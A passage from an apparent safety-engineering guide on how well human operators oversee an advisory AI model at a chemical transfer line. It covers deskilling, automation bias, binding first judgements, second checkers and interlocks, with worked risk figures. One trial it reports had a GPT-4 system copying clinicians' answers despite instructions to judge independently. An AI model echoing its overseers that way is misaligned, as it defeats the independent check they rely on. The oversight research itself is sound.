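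## Can the operator still override after long reliance on the model?

An operator who notices a wrong recommendation must still be able to reject it, and years of relying on the model can weaken that ability. The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process plants. It argues that automating a process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them.

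### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers may automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, but still leave the operators whatever tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection that nobody has designed support for. At the transfer line, the model handles the ordinary transfers, and the operator is left to deal with the ones it gets wrong.

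Another irony is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging the result.

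Bainbridge also wrote that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Later studies of mammogram readers and airport screeners suggest that this is too strong. Her argument about judgement applies even to a fully alert operator, so it does not depend on this claim.

Loss of practice is the irony that matters most for overriding. Skills deteriorate without use, so after years of monitoring, an experienced operator may be no more skilled than an inexperienced one. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Their knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall without frequent use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

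Operators can lose skill even when the system only gives advice. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in "being intelligent" and reacts more slowly than one who worked out the actions independently. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

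### Six steps in an override

To override a wrong recommendation, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, know a better action, have time for that action, have the means to carry it out, and be willing to do so. The miss probability covers only the noticing. Suppose the transfer-line operators notice 90 per cent of wrong recommendations, and then succeed at each of the other five steps 98 per cent of the time:

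0.9 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.81

Operators would fail to override about 19 per cent of wrong recommendations, which gives a risk-reduction factor of about 5 instead of 10. With the shut-off in place, the expected accident rate would be 0.019 a year, nearly twice the plant's target.

Automation can make a fault harder to notice by compensating for it. Bainbridge's example is an automatic controller that keeps correcting for a disturbance, which hides the trend until it is beyond control.

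Diagnosis depends on knowing what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge described manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators who have left the assessment to a model lack that feel when they begin to doubt the model, and the transfer is delayed while they develop it.

Overriding the model is easy at the transfer line because refusing a transfer is always safe, even if the operator does not know what is wrong. If the line carried coolant to a hot reactor, doing nothing could cause the accident. Even at the transfer line, somebody eventually has to decide that the line is safe again. If nobody can judge that without the model, the operator will probably ask the model a second time.

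Operators can lose the time and means to override the model even if they themselves haven't changed. If the model makes assessments faster, the plant may schedule transfers closer together and leave no time for a slow manual check. An operator who has learned to read the plant through the model's screen may also struggle with the gauges behind it. Bainbridge supported a suggestion that plants show their main process information on directly wired displays, which would still work if the computer failed.

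Operators' willingness to override the model depends partly on skill, since skilled operators know they can take over. Someone who has not assessed a transfer alone for five years has good reason to trust the model's judgement over their own. Not all operators are reluctant to override, however. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Doing so gave those operators the practice that she thought automation took away.

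### Pilots who noticed the fault

The best evidence that noticing is not enough comes from airline pilots. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying without the autopilot and the display that shows them how to steer. But when the group flew an arrival without either, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They had more trouble with speed and altitude than with course, but not significantly more than they had with the autopilot on.

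The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight computer. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers then introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings for them. The table gives the number of pilots out of 16.

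| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Got into difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost everyone noticed each fault, but many kept following the faulty instrument. At least nine pilots diagnosed the altimeter fault and still left their altitude. If the experiment had measured only whether people noticed the faults, these pilots would have scored almost perfectly.

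It is less clear that automation caused the problems, because Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without it. The test was also harder than a real flight, since the co-pilot was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight did make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that skills last longer in people who actively follow what the automation is doing, although pilots who concentrate well may simply be better at both following the automation and navigating.

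Overriding the transfer-line model depends almost entirely on cognitive skills. An operator who still knows how to press the button can forget which combination of readings calls for it.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those in the three months after.

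The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

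This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers did not know how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not tell whether the doctors were rushing. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

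The results with AI switched on give further reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, the same kind of system raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look good in such trials partly because it has weakened the doctors in the comparison group. But busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

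Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, although these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

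*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills through AI, and a newer trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

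| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. But the result for experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

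The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss disappears once the AI is withdrawn. That would reassure a hospital that withdraws its system, but it would not help on the transfer line, where operators have to override the model while they are still using it every week. Their task is also harder because the Polish doctors knew on which days they had to search alone, whereas an operator gets no warning that a "safe" from the model is wrong.

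### People who learned with the model

The pilots and the experienced doctors had all learned their work before they came to rely on automation. Bainbridge worried about people who had not, but early evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging than she might have expected. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so the difference may have been due to the individuals.

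In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection without AI also did not decline after they began using AI, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors change over three years whether or not they use AI. Their own results for less experienced doctors are also inconclusive, because all seven had already done at least 100 colonoscopies and three did 25 or fewer after the AI was removed.

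Trainees might also learn more from colonoscopy AI than from the transfer-line model. The colonoscopy system draws a box around a suspicious area, so trainees can see what they overlooked and learn to recognise it. The transfer-line model shows only "safe" or "unsafe", so a new operator could confirm its recommendations for years without learning which readings they depend on.

### Does more automation make taking over harder?

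If relying on automation weakens people, systems that do more of the work might weaken them more. Psychologists call the amount of work a system does its degree of automation. The degree rises as the system moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. It also rises if the system does more of the work at any one stage.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments supported this idea. With more automation, people performed better while the system worked but worse when it failed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises and defends this finding, calling it the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a breakdown. The pattern was stronger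 when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action, but this result came from only six of the experiments, not all of which tested a breakdown.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks, and Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted the results would apply to professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports their experiment with licensed nuclear crews in a full control-room simulator. The crews followed procedures with different amounts of computer support. Their awareness of the situation improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and their handling of failures did not measurably change.

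Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because a valve in the plant failed but the computer support never did. A working support system might well help a crew deal with a failed valve. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important but not whether they knew the current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. Finally, the operators' own ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

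In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. The debate has since shifted to what should count as an automation failure.

The objection about the valve seems logically sound to me. It limits what the nuclear experiment can show about the transfer line, where the danger is that the model itself is wrong.

The meta-analysis does not directly test overriding either, because its figure of −0.34 is for complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. Unlike a wrong "safe", a breakdown is obvious. An engineer can reasonably take the meta-analysis as a warning about systems that choose the action, but neither side's data provide a figure for the transfer line.

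### How an organisation loses the ability to override

A company can lose the ability to override even if its operators keep their skills. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study of the same name. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or misleading.

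Researchers have measured this kind of loss much less than losses of individual skill, but the transfer line shows how it could happen. Suppose that before the plant had the model, checking each transfer took 20 minutes, including a second operator's walk to the drain valve, or about 333 hours a year. Confirming a recommendation takes 2 minutes, or about 33 hours a year, so the company removes the second operator from each shift. The remaining operator can still refuse a transfer but has no one to send to look at the valve. If the safety analysis dates from before the cut, it still credits a check by two people.

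Production pressure can build without anyone ordering operators to ignore safety. A refusal delays a shipment immediately, but nobody sees the accident it may prevent. By the earlier calculation, catching 90 per cent of the dangerous recommendations could mean refusing about 230 safe transfers a year. A manager who reviewed the year's refusals would find nearly all of them unnecessary. If the manager demanded a written explanation for every refusal but none for a confirmation, operators would have an incentive to confirm when in doubt.

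Manual procedures can decay in the same gradual way. Engineers might add a bypass valve and update the model's data, but not the written instructions for assessing the line by hand. Technicians might stop calibrating a gauge that only the manual check used. Staff turnover makes this harder to repair. If a tenth of the operators are replaced each year, within seven years more than half will have joined since the model arrived, and few will remember what the old instructions left out. Even well-kept instructions cannot cover every possibility. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

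### Signs that the ability is going

Several signs are visible in records that a plant probably keeps already, although each has an innocent explanation that an auditor should rule out.

| Sign at the transfer line | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators confirm faster than anyone could read the gauges | They no longer check before approving | They read the gauges before the recommendation appeared |
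| Operators cannot say roughly how full the tanks are without looking | They have stopped following the process | They have just come on shift |
| Nobody has used or revised the manual procedure for years | It may no longer describe the plant | The plant has not changed, and crews rehearse the check in another way |
| Transfers stop whenever the model is unavailable | Nobody can assess the line without it | Management has chosen to stop as a precaution |
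| Operators who refuse a transfer have to justify it, but those who confirm do not | Refusing has become costly | The plant uses the explanations to improve the model |

A very low refusal rate can mean that operators are missing many wrong recommendations. If operators refuse only one safe transfer in 1,000, the signal detection formulas imply that they would miss about 54 per cent of wrong recommendations with a sensitivity of 3, which is high compared with the experiments described earlier. With a sensitivity of 2, they would miss about 86 per cent. Checks with a clear answer, such as whether the drain valve is open, are an exception because they can catch nearly every error of one kind with almost no false refusals. An auditor who finds a low refusal rate should therefore ask which checks the operators make before they confirm.

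Asking operators whether they feel well practised is less useful. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than those who had not.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. The Polish figures show why an auditor also needs a record from before the model arrived. A hospital that began measuring only after it had introduced AI would have seen a detection rate of 25.3 per cent with it and 22.4 per cent without it, and might have concluded that the system was simply helping. Only the earlier figure of 28.4 per cent would have revealed that something had been lost.

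## Which ways of arranging the check make it stronger?

If an audit shows that operators miss too many wrong recommendations, the plant can change what they see, when they see it, which transfers they check, and what protects the plant when they miss an error.

Some invented figures from earlier make the options easier to compare. Suppose tests on stored cases show that operators miss 50 per cent of the model's dangerous errors with its recommendation on the screen, and 30 per cent with it hidden. With one dangerous recommendation a year and a shut-off that has a factor of 10, the plant expects

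1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 accidents a year

or five times its target.

### What a checker needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is close to the idea of credit. An overseer must receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available.

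*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a similar list of conditions and treats each one as necessary, so giving the human more authority cannot make up for bad information, such as a reading from a stuck gauge.

Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found some gaps, such as unclear responsibilities, but did not measure whether using the framework helped overseers catch more errors.

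Giving people more time to decide may make the check stronger. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide instead of 10. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes the wider evidence on time pressure as ambiguous.

AI advice can make people less willing to admit that they are unsure, even when they are paid for accuracy. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no money at stake declined to answer 35 per cent of the time without AI advice, but only 1 per cent of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with advice to just 7 per cent, although it also made them more likely to override the advice. At the transfer line, being unsure is a good reason to keep the valve shut,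 so the plant could add a "not sure" button that stops the transfer and requires no written justification.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An operator who has to assess the line before seeing the recommendation cannot simply adopt the model's answer. Requiring this assessment first is a cognitive forcing function, a procedure that interrupts quick, habitual thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such procedures to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

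Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of the check on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace, with help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click to see it. The table shows what happened when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

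| Arrangement | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose the right ingredient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing (three versions combined) | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

For the transfer line, the first column matters more, because an operator who rejects a wrong "safe" for any reason leaves the valve shut. Forcing would raise the risk-reduction factor from about 1.6 to 2.1, but people subject to it still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting.

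Forcing also has drawbacks. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Across both kinds of design, those who trusted the AI least tended to do best when it was wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing also made people follow less of the AI's correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing procedures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

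Professionals may benefit less than Buçinca's volunteers did. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's opinion immediately, and eight recorded their own first. On findings where experts usually agree, the first group rejected 62 per cent of the AI's wrong opinions and the second group 66 per cent, which reduced the number of wrong opinions accepted by factors of 2.6 and 2.9. With so few radiologists, the difference could be due to chance.

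Once they had recorded an opinion, the radiologists revised only 5 per cent of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. They took no longer overall than the other group, but when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This reluctance to revise lowers accuracy when the AI is usually right, but it is useful in a safety check.

The plant can make the operator's first judgement binding, so that a transfer goes ahead only if the operator records "safe" before seeing the model's recommendation and that recommendation is also "safe". An operator who has recorded "unsafe" cannot then change the judgement to match the model's. If operators judge as well as they did in the tests with the recommendation hidden, the miss rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent and the expected accident frequency from 0.05 to 0.03 a year. This arrangement causes more delay, because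 every mistaken "unsafe" from an operator also stops a transfer.

An operator who knows that the model will check the line next may record "safe" without looking, and the arrangement then fails. To discourage this, the screen could require the operator to enter the drain-valve position and the tank level instead of a verdict.

The model should not see the operator's answer either. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 American clinicians saw a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after giving their own answers. The two groups' overall scores, 85 and 82 per cent respectively, did not differ significantly. But the clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which appeared to copy them despite being told to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's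 diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had not seen any answers.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, rather than helping them spot faulty reasoning.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same in an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Participants had advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw only its verdict. Others also saw an explanation, the separate verdicts it had reached from the photographs and from the specifications, or both.

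| | Verdict only | Verdict, separate verdicts and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The fuller display improved overall accuracy because most of the advice was right, but the factor for catching errors fell from about 1.8 to 1.5. Under the signal detection formulas, sensitivity hardly changed (0.3 to 0.4), while the threshold for overriding rose from 0.3 to 0.6. The separate verdicts seem to have caused most of the harm. People found it persuasive when the two agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. Explanations alone raised acceptance of right advice without significantly reducing overrides of wrong advice.

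Citations can mislead people in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, read a language model's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. Some may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already convinced them, so the citations may not have caused every change of mind. Recording an answer before seeing the advice did not prevent these changes, which is a good argument for making the first judgement binding.

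Explanations can help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Ladkin's proposed list of the model's individual findings would meet that condition if the operator had separate instruments to check them against. Fluent reasoning about why the line is safe probably would not meet it. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding analysis written by a language model made no significant difference to accuracy or overreliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending.

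Showing the AI's confidence might work better, since it can vary from case to case. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing confidence helped people follow right advice and resist wrong advice. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people recovered from the most AI errors when given predicted probabilities and from the fewest when given explanations, but the differences were not statistically significant. Showing confidence fails when the model is confidently wrong, because it gives the operator an extra reason to confirm the model's advice.

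### Sending only some cases to a person

If operators checked only the transfers about which the model was uncertain, they would have more time for each one and would find errors more often. Suppose the model refers 100 of its 1,000 recommendations and these include 60 per cent of its dangerous errors. Operators would then meet a dangerous error about once in 170 checks instead of once in 1,000, which should reduce the prevalence effect. Suppose the extra care reduces their miss rate on referred cases to 20 per cent. Nobody catches the other 40 per cent of errors, so the overall miss rate is

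0.4 + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.52

This is slightly worse than the original check. Even perfect operators would reduce errors by a factor of only 2.5, because the model was confident about two in five of its errors and never sent them for review.

Using the confidence estimate better does not solve this problem. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) compared three designs that estimated whether the AI or the person was more likely to be right, then used that estimate to change the display or the order of work. When the estimate favoured the AI but the AI was wrong, none of the designs did significantly better than the others.

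The plant could instead choose cases by a fixed rule that does not depend on the model's confidence. In an earlier example, a tenth of transfers used an unusual arrangement of valves, and they produced 91 per cent of the model's errors. If operators checked all of these and missed 20 per cent of the errors, the overall miss rate would be

0.09 + (0.91 × 0.2) ≈ 0.27

for the same 100 checks a year. The engineers would first have to find out where the errors cluster, and check again after every change to the model. The rule could also include transfers where an accident would be unusually severe, however confident the model is.

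Either form of referral changes the model's role. If the valve opens without confirmation on the other 900 transfers, the model is no longer advisory for those, and its usage level becomes A1.

People may also react to an AI's choice of when to give advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI that advised on every personal-finance decision with one that withheld advice on some of them. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective AI's advice, apparently because they found it less burdensome, while others tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. At a plant, experienced operators might assume that a model that gives advice only when its confidence is high must be right, and so be less likely to question a confident error.

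### A second person

Two operators who each miss 30 per cent of dangerous errors would together miss only 9 per cent if they failed independently. But suppose a stuck gauge causes a fifth of those errors and both operators read it. They both miss that fifth. To miss 30 per cent overall, each must miss 12.5 per cent of the remaining errors, so together they miss

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125) ≈ 0.21

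The second operator raises the factor from 3.3 to only 4.7, not to 11. If both operators also saw "safe" on the screen before judging, the advice could mislead both, and the gain would be even smaller. Two people who see the same advice and the same gauge are therefore not two independent barriers, even if they never speak to each other.

A second checker can also make the first less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. If sharing the job raised each operator's miss rate from 30 to 55 per cent, the pair would still miss about 30 per cent even if their misses were independent, and the plant would gain nothing by paying for a second person.

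Breast screening often uses double checking, with two readers examining each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI with people as the first reader. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI, so the second readers seem to have been more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8 per cent, compared with 85.0), because it raised more false alarms. The paper also cites a trial in which replacing the second radiologist with AI led to as many cancers being found as before, but 38 per cent more cases needed arbitration.

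At the transfer line, arbitration is unnecessary if either operator's refusal keeps the valve shut. But if each needlessly refuses 5 per cent of the 980 safe transfers, the pair will stop about 96 safe transfers a year, compared with 49 for one operator. The second operator helps most when they use different evidence, for example by walking to the tank and reading a level gauge that feeds neither the model nor the screen. If they do this without knowing the recommendation or the first operator's verdict, the figure of 9 per cent becomes plausible.

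### Information the model does not have

The plant could also give its operators a new source of evidence, such as a camera pointed at the drain valve. This improves the checker's knowledge and reduces dependence. Mishra's separate verdicts were not new evidence, because participants could already see the photographs and specifications they were based on.

Suppose an open drain valve accounts for a third of the model's dangerous errors. With the camera, operators miss only 3 per cent of these, but they still miss 30 per cent of the rest:

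(1/3 × 0.03) + (2/3 × 0.3) = 0.21

The model could be given the camera too. If it then stopped making drain-valve errors, it would make two-thirds of a dangerous error a year. Operators would miss 30 per cent of those, leaving 0.2 a year, which is practically the same as when only the operators have the camera. The human check reduces errors by a larger factor in that case (4.8 instead of 3.3), but the plant is no safer. A captive key on the drain valve would also leave about 0.2 a year, and it is the best of the three options because it does not rely on anyone looking at a picture.

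Separate information is most valuable for dangers that engineers cannot easily turn into a rule or a model input, such as an unusual smell or a contractor's remark that a pipe is still open. It helps only if operators have time to seek it out and permission to act on it. A later upgrade can also unintentionally end the separation by feeding the operators' gauge into the model.

### Scheduled work without the model

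Regular unaided work is the most direct remedy for lost skill. Gaube and colleagues call for deliberate investment in maintaining overseers' abilities, but they do not propose a practice schedule, and the pilot and colonoscopy studies described earlier did not test one. It is therefore unclear how much practice is enough.

The obvious method is to switch the model off for one transfer in ten. If an unaided assessment takes 20 minutes instead of 2, this costs only 30 hours a year. However, the line is in a dangerous state at about 2 of those 100 transfers. If unaided operators overlook one dangerous state in ten, the practice sessions alone would add

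2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 accidents a year

after the shut-off, or twice the plant's whole target. The model is usually right, and switching it off removes its correct warnings along with its errors.

Operators can practise without this risk if the model keeps running, hidden from them, and its warning still blocks the valve. They make a full assessment alone, record it, and then compare it with the model's. Few real transfers are dangerous, so the plant would also need drills on stored or simulated dangerous cases, including some where the model was wrong. The practice fails if crews do it only on quiet day shifts, or if managers treat a slow assessment as poor performance.

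### A conventional interlock beneath the person

Even with all these changes, operators still miss some errors. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system because it cannot address every risk. An interlock is equipment, such as the shut-off at the transfer line, that physically prevents an unsafe action. It stops some of the errors operators miss from causing accidents, though it does not make operators more attentive.

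If operators miss 50 per cent of dangerous recommendations, the plant needs a shut-off with a factor of 50. If a binding first judgement reduces the miss rate to 30 per cent, a factor of 30 is enough. But operators may relax when they know that strong equipment protects them. If they missed 80 per cent, the shut-off with a factor of 50 would leave 0.016 accidents a year, more than the plant can tolerate. The shut-off with a factor of 100 considered earlier would keep accidents at a tolerable rate even then, as long as the model made only its usual errors.

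The equipment costs money to install and test. It can also stop safe transfers, and if this happens often, crews will be tempted to bypass it. It protects only against dangers that engineers can specify and measure. A pressure sensor, for example, will not detect the wrong liquid in a tank. For other dangers, the operator may still be the last barrier.

### Which problem each arrangement addresses

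The table gives a judgement for the transfer line, based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

| Arrangement | Automation bias | Fading attention | Dependence | Lost skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding judgement before the advice | Strong help | Some help, if operators enter readings | Removes the influence of the advice, but not of a shared gauge | Helps through regular practice |
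| Explanations and confidence displays | Can make it worse | Little effect | Help only if operators can verify them separately | May help new operators learn |
| Referral of selected cases | Uncertain | Helps on referred cases | None for confident errors | Less practice on routine transfers |
| Second person | Helps if the advice is hidden | Can help, or make both less careful | Helps with separate evidence | Little effect |
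| Information the model lacks | Some help | Little effect | Strong help | Little effect |
| Unaided practice | Some help | Some help | Little effect | Strong help |
| Interlock | None | None | None between person and model, but limits the harm | None |

The plant should probably begin with the interlock, since engineers can establish its factor without predicting how people will behave. The next best choice is a binding first judgement, which helps with all four problems and would take about 83 hours a year at 5 minutes a transfer. Adding the drain-valve camera would make the miss rate about 21 per cent on the invented figures. With the existing shut-off, the expected number of accidents would still be 0.021 a year, so the plant would need either a shut-off with a factor of at least 21 or a second checker with separate evidence.

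## How is the credit for a human check calculated and tested?

Operators can miss a wrong recommendation, or notice it and fail to override it. A claim for credit has to combine both failures, and the company then has to test the claim on the people who do the job.

### The calculation

If m is the miss probability and u is the chance that an operator notices an error but does not successfully override it, the check's PFD is

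q = m + (1 − m) × u

Suppose u is 0.05 at the transfer line. One noticed error in twenty then takes effect anyway, perhaps because a supervisor talks the operator out of refusing. The values of m come from the THERP equations described earlier, for operators who would miss a tenth of errors unrelated to the model's. Under low dependence, m is 0.145:

q = 0.145 + (0.855 × 0.05) ≈ 0.19

This is a risk-reduction factor of 5.3. Under high dependence, m is 0.55:

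q = 0.55 + (0.45 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57

The factor is then only 1.7. The plant needs a total factor of 100 to get from one dangerous recommendation a year to 0.01 accidents a year, so another safeguard must provide a factor of at least 100 × q.

| Dependence | m | q | Factor of the human check | Factor needed from another safeguard | Accidents a year with the existing shut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
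| Zero | 0.1 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 15 | 0.015 |
| Low | 0.145 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 19 | 0.019 |
| Moderate | 0.23 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 27 | 0.027 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.7 | 57 | 0.057 |

The existing shut-off, with its factor of 10, is too weak in every row. It would meet the target only if operators missed no more than about 5 per cent of the model's errors. Even operators who noticed every error could not achieve a factor above 1 ÷ u, or 20, because some overrides would still fail. Under high dependence, however, making every override succeed would hardly help, because operators miss most of the errors.

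The formula covers only accidents that follow a wrong "safe" advisory. If operators can also force a transfer against a correct warning, the analyst has to add the resulting accidents separately.

### A Bayesian framework for the same risk

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide the expected loss from each decision into three parts:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

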